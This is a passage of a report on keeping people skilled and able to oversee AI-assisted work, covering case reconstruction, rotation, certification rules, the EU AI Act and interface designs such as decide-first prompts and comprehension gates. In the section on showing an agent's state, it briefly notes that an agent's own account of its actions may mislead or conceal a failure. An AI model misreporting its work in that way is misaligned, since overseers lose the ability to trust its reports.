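Working through many finished cases may not be enough either. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 doctors with little experience of thyroid images studied 3,000 cases on their own. Their unaided accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%, but the share of malignant growths they recognized stayed at about 70%. The 18 radiology trainees improved, while the eight readers from other departments did not. People may need some grounding before they can learn much from cases alone, though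 eight readers are too few to be sure.

### Keeping hindsight out

Once people know how a case ended, they tend to think the outcome was easier to foresee than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. A handler who has heard about the surveyor's report will look for signs of a slow leak and find the rot at once. The handler may conclude that the colleague who approved the claim was careless, and learn nothing about how to spot the next slow leak.

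The facilitator must hide the outcome as well as the AI's answer and, if possible, the fact that anything went wrong. To do this, the facilitator can mix failed cases with sound ones and give them to people who did not work on them. Somebody who doesn't know the outcome should assemble the files and include everything that had arrived by the date of the decision, because a facilitator who knows the answer may pick out the evidence that points to it.

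A set of only failures would also teach people to reject everything. A study by Cabitza and Vicente had a similar flaw. In it, 289 medical students used different kinds of AI support to diagnose simulated patients, and one group learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyzes the students' later answers on 30 unaided cases, but the correct answer in every case was "positive". A higher score could therefore mean that students had learned to recognize the hidden sign, or just that they said "positive" more often.

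Participants should judge the original decision by what its maker could have known, because the outcome doesn't reliably show how careful the decision was. If the photograph had arrived after the payment, approving the claim might have been reasonable, and the lesson would be to ask for photographs earlier.

Sometimes the original materials already contain the AI's work. If an AI wrote the only notes of the client's phone call, a handler who reads them is still relying on the AI, so the firm would need the recording or a different case. Firms also cannot reconstruct failures they never discovered, so reconstructions will miss some of the errors that are hardest to notice. Firms can plant errors to cover some of these.

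### Rebuilding a team's understanding of its software

Software developers who no longer understand their own system can rebuild that understanding by reconstructing an old failure. They go back to the code as it was at the time, trace the likely cause without AI and predict what the program will do with certain inputs. Then they run it and compare their explanation with the repair that worked. Running the program shows what it does, but not why somebody built it that way. Storey argues that remedying cognitive debt also means recovering those reasons, and that they are spread across people, documents, tests and conversations as well as code.

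Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 practitioner sources and collected ways to do this. Developers walk colleagues through the code, or talk to whoever maintained an older part of it. Some teams set aside time in each work cycle to review changes made largely by AI. One source suggests that developers retype a complicated AI-written algorithm together while discussing it. Another recommends a quarterly check in which a team picks AI-written files that change often and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. Practitioners also propose rotating responsibility for parts of the code and checking that developers understand a change before they accept it.

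Refactoring, or reorganizing code without changing what it does, is another common suggestion, because people have to understand code to improve it themselves. They can skip that step when AI does the reorganizing. Clearer code may be easier to read, but people still have to read it to understand it. In *Improving Code Comprehension through Cognitive-Load Aware Automated Refactoring for Novice Programmers* (2026), novices rated their understanding of a program's purpose at 3.23 out of 5 before an automated tool had reorganized the code and 3.8 afterwards, though these are self-ratings, not test results.

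The evidence for all these methods is mainly reports from people who use or recommend them. Of the review's 76 sources, 58 were practitioners' articles and 11 came from companies or vendors. Tavantzis and colleagues scored each source for quality and excluded those that only repeated Storey's original post. They did not test whether any method works, and they chose not to count how often sources mentioned each one. Storey co-wrote the review and wrote at least two of its sources, so it is not an independent check on Storey's ideas.

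### Can AI write the explanation?

*Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype meant to reduce cognitive debt while leaving the thinking to people. Developers build a map of their project from waypoints, such as a user's need, a design decision, a piece of code, a test or an open question. They link the waypoints and arrange some into a tour, with comments explaining how one leads to the next. AI tools compare the map with recent changes, point out what is missing or out of date, and prompt the developer to explain it. By default, people write the explanations. Storey expects that choosing what matters and putting it into words will build the tour author's understanding as well as the reader's.

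Storey tried this on the prototype's own code. In one evening of AI-assisted work, Storey made more than 20 sets of changes without recording any of them on the map. The next day, an AI tool compared the changes with the map. At the top of its list was the decision to give each student team its own site and database, which contradicted an earlier decision still on record. A new colleague relying on the map would have learned the opposite of what the code did. Storey wrote down the reasons some days later and found this helped when returning to the project after several weeks.

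The AI found the contradiction, but only Storey could explain that the separate databases were a quick stopgap. If Storey had left the project or forgotten, the reason might have been lost. So far, the evidence is one developer's experience with a tool they designed, and Storey calls the prototype's benefit "not a validated claim (yet)". An earlier version, about 20 years ago, struggled to find users because the tours were hard to keep up to date.

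Other tools, such as DeepWiki and Google's Code Wiki, have AI write the whole account. Several practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review also use AI to explain unfamiliar code, produce video walkthroughs or quiz developers. This takes little effort, and it may be the only practical way to begin learning a large system whose developers have left. Other practitioners object that an AI may invent a convincing reason for a decision, and that a team can mistake having an explanation for understanding the code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) reports that, on more complex programming tasks, AI assistants saved students time without improving their understanding of the code. Students also tended to prefer the AI's explanations to their own.

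An AI-written explanation may reduce cognitive debt or hide it, depending partly on what it explains. Developers can check an explanation of how code works by running the code, but they cannot check an explanation of why a colleague chose a design if nobody recorded the reason. A plausible guess could then become the team's official history. Even a correct explanation reduces the debt only if developers can later manage without it. A team can test this by putting the explanation away, asking developers to predict the effect of a change, and then making the change in a test copy. Storey plans to compare tours written by people, by AI and by both, with this kind of prediction as one measure.

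## Rotation and certification

Unaided work, retraining and case reconstruction preserve skill only if people do them. The FAA recommended manual flying for years without knowing how often pilots did it. Rotation puts practice into the work schedule, so nobody has to volunteer for it. Certification checks whether people practiced or, better, whether they kept the skill.

### What rotation is for

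Rotation means moving people between tasks, or between versions of one task, on a schedule. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for people who oversee AI agents. They expect it to prevent fatigue and "cognitive surrender", or handing one's judgment over to the AI. Employers also rotate staff so that knowledge does not rest with one person, and each of these purposes needs a different schedule.

To relieve fatigue, an employer has to rotate people between tasks within a shift, because attention to a quiet display fades within about half an hour. The new task can also use AI, as long as it is different enough. Breaks or handing over to a colleague may work just as well. The benefit is immediate but does not build up. A reviewer who alternates between approving an agent's code and approving its contracts may stay alert all day but does not practice programming or drafting.

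To maintain their skills, people have to rotate into work without AI for long enough to finish whole cases. The supporting evidence comes mostly from pilots, and none of the studies tested rotation itself. Besides the German simulator studies, Gan and Gan cite tests by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), which found that airline pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. The Polish endoscopists worked unaided in almost half their cases and still found fewer growths, which suggests that some unaided work may not be enough to maintain skill.

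The size of the team determines how much practice each person gets. Suppose people take week-long turns at one desk where they work without AI. In a team of six, each person spends almost nine weeks a year at that desk, with five weeks between turns. In a team of 24, each person gets about two weeks a year, with more than five months between turns. A growing team therefore needs more desks without AI to keep everyone in practice.

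Rotation to spread knowledge can be much slower. Tavantzis and colleagues note that not everyone has to know everything, as long as the team knows whom to ask. AccComp lost the one accountant whose job was to keep the others up to date. If the firm had passed that role to someone new each year, several people would have had a reason to learn the rules. Moving people too quickly has the opposite effect, because someone who takes over a client for a month may move on before understanding the files. Developers recommend rotation for spreading knowledge, but nobody seems to have measured whether it works in AI-assisted teams.

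Rotation can also leave out the most important role. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, while its list of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, grew by only 31.9%, so each handled 14.1 submissions, up from 11.6. These figures measure workload, not skill, but an office can have the same imbalance. A firm that rotates everyone through first reviews but leaves the final decision to one manager still depends on that manager.

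### Telling rest from skill

If reviewers catch more planted errors after an employer introduces hourly rotation, they may be less tired rather than more skilled. To find out, the employer could compare two groups that change tasks equally often, one moving between different AI-assisted tasks and the other between assisted and unassisted work. Some months later, both groups would take a test without AI when well rested. If the group that did some unassisted work scored higher, practice would be the likely reason. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

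The same confusion can affect decisions about individuals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining, but these address different problems. To find out which problem a reviewer has, the employer could first give them similar cases after a rest. If they now catch the errors, they were probably tired. If they still miss them, they could try more cases without seeing the AI's answer. A reviewer who solves those has the skill but defers to the AI, and one who can't needs training. Each step takes several cases, because even good reviewers miss some errors.

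### What a certificate can prove

A certificate is a formal statement by an employer or an authority that someone meets the standard for a job. It is usually valid for a limited time and may be based on attendance, recent practice or performance.

A certificate of attendance is the weakest evidence that someone can do a task. Amy attended AccComp's internal training without paying attention, and a certificate would still have recorded her as trained. A log of recent practice shows that someone did the task but not how well. A performance test shows how well they did it, but only on that day and on those cases. Regulators of dangerous work tend to require both recent practice and tests, and the American rules for nuclear reactor operators are a detailed example.

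### Reactor operators and airline pilots

*Licenses* (2026), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires nuclear power plant operators to do the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11% of a full-time schedule. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction before working independently again. These hours must include a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts, so the returning operator regains practice and learns the plant's current state.

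The 40 hours are the same whether someone missed one shift or all of them. Counting shifts by calendar quarter leaves another gap, since an operator could work seven shifts in early January and the next seven in late June, and remain active despite more than five months away from the controls.

Few ordinary shifts include an emergency, so operators also go through a requalification program in cycles of at most two years. Each year, operators in the standard program practice startups, shutdowns, manual control of the steam generators or their water supply, and losses of coolant or electrical power. Every two years, they practice other events, including failed nuclear instruments and a malfunction of an automatic control system, which is the closest equivalent to an AI that gives bad answers. Plants can use a different program if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it.

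Nuclear plant operators must pass a written examination and an annual operating test, in which they carry out a broad sample of the necessary actions. Trainers or supervisors also watch how they respond to real or simulated emergencies, and those who do badly receive extra training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can give the tests itself or accept the plant owner's certification that its operators passed. The owner knows the plant best, but it has a reason to pass operators because it needs enough of them to run the plant.

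These rules were current as of August 2026. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) listed them among the regulations due for revision. gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reports that in September the agency proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff.

*Pilot qualification* (2026), also in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets a simpler minimum for airline pilots, who must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of airplane within the preceding 90 days. They can make these in an approved simulator. Because the 90 days are counted back from each flight, pilots cannot practice at the start of one quarter and then wait until the end of the next.

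Pilots who miss the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument landing at the lowest permitted limits. The check pilot must certify that they are proficient and can require more maneuvers first. For pilots who meet the minimum, three routine landings are enough under this rule, although other rules require regular checks.

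The airline rule does not require pilots to switch off the autopilot. The general rule for pilots who carry passengers, *Recent flight experience* (2022), counts a landing only if the pilot was the "sole manipulator of the flight controls", so two pilots cannot both count the same landing. An office that sets a minimum number of unaided cases needs a similar condition, or people may count cases that a colleague or an AI largely solved.

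There is little evidence on what these minimums achieve. Haslbeck and Kirchner tested long-haul captains who were making roughly ten landings in 90 days, more than three times the American minimum. About a quarter of them still exceeded the license limits when they had to land by hand, so three landings are unlikely to preserve precise manual flying. Landings also don't test the navigation and diagnosis skills that gave Casner's pilots the most trouble.

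The reactor rules at least add practice and tests for rare events, though the evidence Gan and Gan reviewed does not isolate their effect either. Both industries' rules concern older automation, and the numbers they set cannot be used to decide how many tax reports or code reviews a person needs to do.

### Test sets for breast-screening readers

Breast screening offers better evidence on whether a test reflects performance at work. Readers, the specialists who examine the X-ray images, see few cancers. According to *Look how far we have come*, about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened in high-income countries have the disease, so a reader who examines 5,000 women's images a year would see 40 to 75 cancers. A missed cancer may not be found until the next screening, one to three years later, so ordinary audits can take years to identify a weak reader.

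All breast screening readers in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that tests them on cases for which the organizers already know the answer. Twice a year it offers a test set of 60 cases that mixes difficult cancers with normal and benign images, as Chen, James and colleagues (2023) describe in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*.

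The scheme can distinguish beginners from experienced readers. In *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (2016), Chen compared 59 newcomers with 726 experienced readers on the same cases. Newcomers correctly recalled 72.9% of the women who needed further tests, and experienced readers 85.9%. Newcomers correctly cleared 85.9% of the other women, and experienced readers 83.6%. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 1.7 for newcomers and 2.1 for experienced readers. Chen's text contradicts the figures by describing newcomers as worse at clearing healthy women. If the two clearance figures were swapped, the gap in d′ would be wider. Experienced readers had taken the test before, so familiarity may explain some of their advantage.

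Scores on the test are also related to results in the clinic. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their real screening work. They scored the test by the area under the curve, the chance that a reader finds a random cancer case more suspicious than a random healthy one. Readers who detected many cancers at work scored higher than those who detected few cancers and recalled many healthy women.

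That relationship was statistically significant but weak. The researchers sorted readers into four groups by their real-life results, and their statistics imply that group membership explained only about 4% of the variation in test scores. The true link may be stronger, because the grouping discards information and chance affects how many cancers each reader sees. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018) report in *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance* that an earlier regional study had found a strong correlation for cancer detection.

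Chance also makes it risky to pass or fail someone on a single set. Suppose 30 of the 60 cases were cancers and readers had to catch 70% of them to pass. A reader who catches 80% in the long run would fail about 6% of the time, and one who catches only 60% would pass about 18% of the time. A low score is a good reason to retest a reader or look at their clinical results, but not to take away their job.

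It is less clear whether taking such tests makes readers better. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers from before to after they began using test sets. Readers who caught more of the cancers in the test tended to improve their real detection rate more (a correlation of 0.69), but so did readers who cleared fewer of the healthy cases (a correlation of −0.53 between the share cleared and the improvement). Some readers may therefore have found more cancers because they flagged more images, without getting better at telling cancers from healthy cases. The study was also observational, so it cannot show that the tests caused the gains.

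In 2021 PERFORMS introduced an optional set designed to reduce false alarms, with images that look suspicious but need no further tests. Chen, James and colleagues compared 317 readers' results on regular sets before and after the optional one, and found that the readers recalled significantly fewer cases afterwards. The cases in the two regular sets may have differed, and fewer recalls are an improvement only if readers don't also miss more cancers. Still, the result suggests that a targeted test can change how people judge cases.

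### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers should be able under the Act to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and override, reverse or disregard that output. Under Article 26, organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

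These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments followed in 2026, so employers should check the amended Act for the date that applies to their kind of system.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work. Nor does it specify how to verify that they would be competent if an automated component were unavailable. A bank could appoint an experienced loan officer, provide a course on automation bias, and leave the officer in charge for five years without the officer ever assessing a loan unaided. By then, the officer might no longer have the competence they had when appointed.

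There is a case for leaving the details open, because the Act covers many kinds of work and a minimum that suits one would be pointless in another. Even the American reactor rules require only four hours a quarter at reactors that don't generate power. But the Act could have required each organization to choose a minimum and test whether it was enough. Employers can still do this by recording the cases each overseer handles without AI and testing every year how well overseers detect errors. How much skill employers should require depends on how much harm an undetected error would do.

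### When a certificate misleads

Once people must pass a test to keep their jobs, trainers will concentrate on whatever it contains. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this danger for measures of oversight in general, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. At AccComp, accountants who knew that every test included a missing tax entry would have learned to look for that entry and perhaps nothing else. Testers can reduce the problem by using new cases each time and including some types of error that the training left out. They can also compare scores with results at work, as the PERFORMS researchers did. Employers still need to plant errors unannounced to see whether people are as careful on an ordinary day as they are during a test.

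A certificate can also outlast the skill it describes. If reviewers' accuracy gains from training halved every 6.5 months, as in the large analysis of procedural skills, about 28% would remain after a year and 8% after two. A two-year certificate without a practice requirement could then be nearly worthless by the time it expires. Reactor operators hold their licenses for six years, but the quarterly shifts and annual tests make the long term less risky.

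A certificate can become outdated even if its holder's skill has not faded. Someone who learned to catch the typical mistakes of one version of an AI may not recognize those of the next. Reactor operators must keep up with changes to their plant's design and procedures. After each major AI update, an employer could likewise repeat the part of a test that uses AI output, and leave the unaided part on its usual schedule.

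A certification pass earned with the AI on can be misleading because the reviewer may fail without it. If the pass mark were 80%, the average reviewer in Gan and Gan's simulated organization would pass with the checker on (91.1%) and fail with it off (50%). Shen and Tamkin found in their pilots that switching the AI off also requires supervision.

An unaided test alone would not be enough. John, AccComp's team leader, would probably have passed one and then gone back to accepting whatever the software produced. The test should therefore have a second part that gives people the AI's answers, some of them wrong, and counts how many errors they catch and how many correct answers they reject. The employer should record the two results separately, because a good score on this part cannot make up for failing the unaided one.

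## Interfaces that make people think before they accept

John, the team leader at AccComp, knew enough to question the depreciation software but did not in his everyday work. A different screen might have prompted him to, and unlike an annual course or test, it would have affected every report he signed. People who ask for a "clearer interface" may want either of two things, and a design can achieve one without the other. Some designs show a system's state so that a person can step in when something goes wrong. Others make the person reason about a case before accepting the machine's output, which may also keep their skill in use.

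### Showing the state of the system

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten of the destroyer's sailors died. The crew controlled the ship's steering and speed through touchscreens. Shortly before the collision, the commanding officer ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles from the helmsman, and during the handover somebody also transferred the steering by mistake. The helmsman thought the steering had failed. When the second sailor tried to slow the ship, he slowed only the left propeller, because the two throttles were not linked on the screen. The difference in thrust made the ship turn faster toward the tanker. Nobody else on the bridge noticed the mismatch, according to the official findings reprinted in PassageMaker.

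The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the touchscreen had made such errors more likely, partly because the sailor could not feel that the throttles were in different positions (Task & Purpose, *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*). The Navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and then decided to install physical throttles on the destroyers with this touchscreen system, starting in 2020 (USNI News, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, 2019). Anyone on the bridge can see from the levers what the crew has ordered from each engine, and a lock can join the two levers.

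The screens were only part of the problem. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The board's seven recommendations included better manuals and proof that sailors could operate every function of the system, but not physical throttles. The news reports also predate the first installation of the throttles, so they cannot show whether crews now make fewer mistakes. A lever can show that the propellers are mismatched, but that helps only sailors who know what this does to a ship and how to correct it.

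The McCain's touchscreen controls were not AI, but office software can hide its state in the same way. AccComp's accountants could see the program's explanations only by opening them, which they rarely did. A line on every report listing the tax entries the software had booked would have been harder to miss.

Showing what an AI agent is doing is harder. Mitchell and colleagues want interfaces that preserve "situation awareness", meaning that overseers perceive and understand what is going on. But an agent produces too much detail to follow, and its own account of its actions may be misleading or conceal a failure. A list of the files it changed or the payments it made, taken directly from the system's records, is therefore better than a summary the agent wrote.

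### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own, an effect called anchoring. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to interrupt this. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes professionals pause before they commit to a decision.

The best-known test with AI advice comes from Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They analyzed the answers of 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI gave advice that was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion at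 once with an explanation, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- They made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
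|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people still followed almost half of the wrong suggestions. People who never saw the AI did much better on the same questions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

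The forcing designs did not raise overall accuracy, because people rejected slightly more good advice as well as more bad advice. The averages imply that people turned down a correct suggestion about 28% of the time when they saw it at once and 33% of the time with a forcing design. Treating rejected bad advice as hits and rejected good advice as false alarms gives a d′ of roughly 0.2 without a forcing design and 0.5 with one. The forcing designs therefore seem to have made people somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious, but they were still poor at it.

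When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average, they rated the forcing designs as more complex, though not significantly less pleasant to use. An employer who chooses the interface that staff say they prefer may therefore let more errors through.

Buçinca's team also divided participants by their "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and concluded that mostly high scorers benefited. When the AI was wrong, only high scorers improved significantly at choosing both the right ingredient and its replacement, from 2% to 11%. But both groups made similar gains in spotting the right ingredient, with high scorers improving from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%. The evidence that these designs help less motivated people less is therefore mixed. High scorers also liked the forcing designs less than low scorers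 did.

### What newer experiments add

There appears to be no exact replication of the meal experiment that failed to find its effect. Later studies used different tasks, and some show conditions in which the approach does not work.

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested the decide-first design on 130 people, using two well-known puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People without AI scored 33% on average, and those who could consult ChatGPT from the start scored 49%. Those who answered alone before consulting it scored 67%, up from 38% on their first answers, and they asked it about twice as many questions as the group with immediate access.

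ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were always correct, so participants were right to follow them. The result suggests that struggling with a problem makes people more willing to seek help and use it, but does not show that they would have caught a mistake. The decide-first group also saw each puzzle twice, and the second look may have helped by itself.

A study of AI-written plans is more relevant to office work. AI tools increasingly list the steps they propose to take before or alongside a draft, and users may approve a sensible-looking list without much thought. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review such plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before deciding whether a draft was ready, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to work out how the result would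 change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Combining it with the what-if question was no better and may have been worse, so adding questions does not reliably strengthen a check. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, which is a second case of users preferring a less effective design.

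Deciding first also takes time that people may not have. In Zhi, Kumar and Lee's *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), 393 people read a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and wrote an essay defending a decision about a civic problem. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a chatbot throughout, only in the first third of that time, only in the last third, or not at all.

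People given 30 minutes wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents when they began on their own than when they had the chatbot from the start. With 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so the ratings would not have revealed either effect. A firm that requires reviewers to decide first but leaves their deadlines unchanged could therefore make their work worse.

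A 30-second delay on each item adds 100 minutes a day for a reviewer who handles 200 items. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only where they are likely to improve the decision, for example when the AI is uncertain. That saves time but would miss the errors an AI makes confidently. An employer could cover some of those by also applying the delay to a random sample of cases.

Reviewers cannot always produce a complete answer before seeing the AI's, because nobody would write a thousand lines of code just to compare them with an agent's version. But they can write down what they expect, such as which parts of the program should change and what could go wrong. Some practitioners whose advice Tavantzis and colleagues collected go further and write the outline of the code themselves, then let the AI fill it in.

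### Hints instead of solutions

A forcing function delays the AI's answer or makes people work before they accept it. A guided tutor withholds the answer and gives hints, so the learner has to finish the problem. The main evidence for this approach is a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024).

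In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practiced it and then took an exam without notes or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only books and notes. Another had an open chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The third had a tutor based on the same model but instructed to give hints, not the full answer. Teachers had also given the tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

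| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

During practice, students using the chatbot scored 48% higher than those using books and notes, and students using the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the tutor did about as well as that group. The tutor prevented the harm, but its large improvement in practice scores did not carry over to the exam.

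An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines why the chatbot did harm. The chatbot's mistakes do not seem to be the reason. It gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but its logical errors on a practice problem did not significantly worsen its users' results on the matching exam problem. The most common message students sent was "What is the answer?" Bastani's team therefore concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. The tutor differed from the chatbot both in having correct solutions and in giving hints, so the experiment cannot show how much the hints alone achieved.

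The students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those with the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought it had improved their exam performance. Employees who say an AI tool is teaching them a lot may be making the same mistake.

Other studies of students suggest that the kind of help matters. In Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay with or without AI. On an unaided test a week later, those who had used the AI as a tutor had kept their gains, while the gains of those who had it write for them had faded. Students got access to the AI by lottery but chose how to use it, so those who used it as a tutor may have been keener to learn. In a British classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025),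 an AI tutor helped students correct their mistakes as well as human tutors did, but the trial measured only short-term effects.

People may want more help than is best for them. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), a paper on how the length of AI answers affects error detection, cites an experiment in which people preferred a high level of assistance but got better test results with an intermediate level.

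### From students to employees

The Turkish experiment shows that good work done with AI can hide poor learning, and that the tool's design can affect how much people learn. Both points probably apply to newcomers at work, who are also learning something for the first time. The results are much less relevant to experienced staff. The students had no established skill to lose, so the experiment provides evidence about never-skilling rather than deskilling.

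The study also did not test oversight. The exam problems closely resembled the practice problems, and nobody asked the students to find errors in an AI's answer.

Work also gives people feedback that a practice session may lack. The customer-support agents, for example, may have learned from customers' reactions. But employees don't always get this feedback, and AI can mislead them too. Tsipursky describes a study of 758 knowledge workers who did consulting tasks. On a problem the researchers chose because the AI was bad at it, people with AI were 19% less likely to find the correct solution than people without it.

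Employers will also find the guided tutor hard to copy, because it had a teacher's solution to every problem and no such solution exists for a new insurance claim or tax return. If the AI's own answer is wrong, its hints may lead an employee to the same mistake. Guided tutoring is therefore safer on finished cases with established outcomes, which a firm can use to train newcomers. On live cases, an AI could instead point to evidence the employee has not yet opened, without suggesting a conclusion.

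### Explaining work before accepting it

Software developers have proposed a stricter check, the comprehension gate, where nobody may accept AI-generated code until they show that they understand it. Tavantzis and colleagues found several versions in practitioners' writing. One requires at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it goes live. Another requires the developer to explain how the code normally works, how it can fail and why they chose that approach. One practitioner describes an AI agent that quizzes developers and blocks a change until they can explain it.

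These proposals respond to a common problem. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 93.1% of 116 developers surveyed in Bangladesh agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. Nearly all had accepted AI-generated code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who said they read code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs, but this is a correlation in self-reported data.

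Automated tests, the usual check in software, are a poor measure of whether developers understand their code. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, the developer whose code passed all 13 tests had pasted in the first solution GitHub Copilot offered, and scored only 5 out of 13 on comprehension.

A checkbox labeled "I understand this change" would not help much, because people can overestimate their understanding. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, about half of the participants rated their understanding of the AI-assisted program as equal to that of the program they had written alone, but on average they found fewer of the errors planted in the AI-assisted one. In interviews, all of them agreed that they generally understand generated code less well, and three were certain that no amount of effort could close the gap.

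A gate therefore has to require something that only a person who understands the work can produce. A written explanation is weak evidence, because the developer can get one from the AI. A colleague could instead ask the developer to predict, unaided, what the program will do, as in a case reconstruction. In other office work, a manager could ask which fact in the file would change the recommendation. At AccComp, John could probably have answered such questions about a depreciation report. Amy and Mary could not have answered them for the difficult cases. The gate would have shown that they needed training but would not have provided it.

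No experiment appears to have tested whether comprehension gates at work reduce errors or preserve skill. The closest evidence that Ghosh and colleagues cite is that beginning programmers stayed engaged when they had to set out their reasoning step by step before receiving AI-generated code. A gate at work also has to withstand deadlines. A team that produces more code than its members can explain must either accept less code or treat the gate as a formality.

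### Explanations from the AI

Comprehension gates make a person explain the work, whereas in many interfaces the AI explains it to the person. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, similarly distinguishes methods that make users weigh the evidence themselves from methods that help them understand the AI and its reliability.

AI explanations can help people understand AI output. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* describes a tool called Ivie, which attaches short explanations to newly generated code. Programmers using it answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for those using a chatbot in their code editor. But a programmer can understand what code does without noticing that it is the wrong thing to do.

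Explanations have a poorer record when people must judge whether the AI is right. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) had tutors and members of the public judge tutoring decisions with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Wrong suggestions led people into error whether they came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. With only a label, tutors went wrong in 66% of these cases and members of the public in 75.5%, a significant difference. With written reasoning but no highlights, the two groups did not differ significantly. Fluent reasoning may have cancelled some of the advantage of the tutors' experience, though the lack of a significant difference does not prove it.

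In the meal experiment, people who saw explanations still did very badly when the AI was wrong, so the explanations did not prevent overreliance. The experiment is often taken as evidence against explanations, but it cannot show that they made overreliance worse, because everyone who got a suggestion also got an explanation. Stronger evidence of false confidence comes from the medical students who made worse diagnoses after reading misleading AI explanations, and from the programmers who became more confident after reading poor ones.

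Contrastive explanations, which give the reasons for the AI's choice over a plausible alternative, may encourage thinking. Trattner reports a 2025 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on recommending exercises, in which people who had seen contrastive explanations did better on their own immediately afterwards than people who had seen ordinary, one-sided ones. This is one of the few results in which an interface improved unaided performance, but the comparison was with another kind of AI help, not with practice alone.

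An interface could also show the evidence and ask for the reader's judgment before revealing the AI's verdict and explanation. The reader could then test the explanation against their own view. When an explanation contains checkable claims, such as a quoted invoice or a cited rule, a link to the original is more useful than another paragraph of reasoning.

### Skill months later

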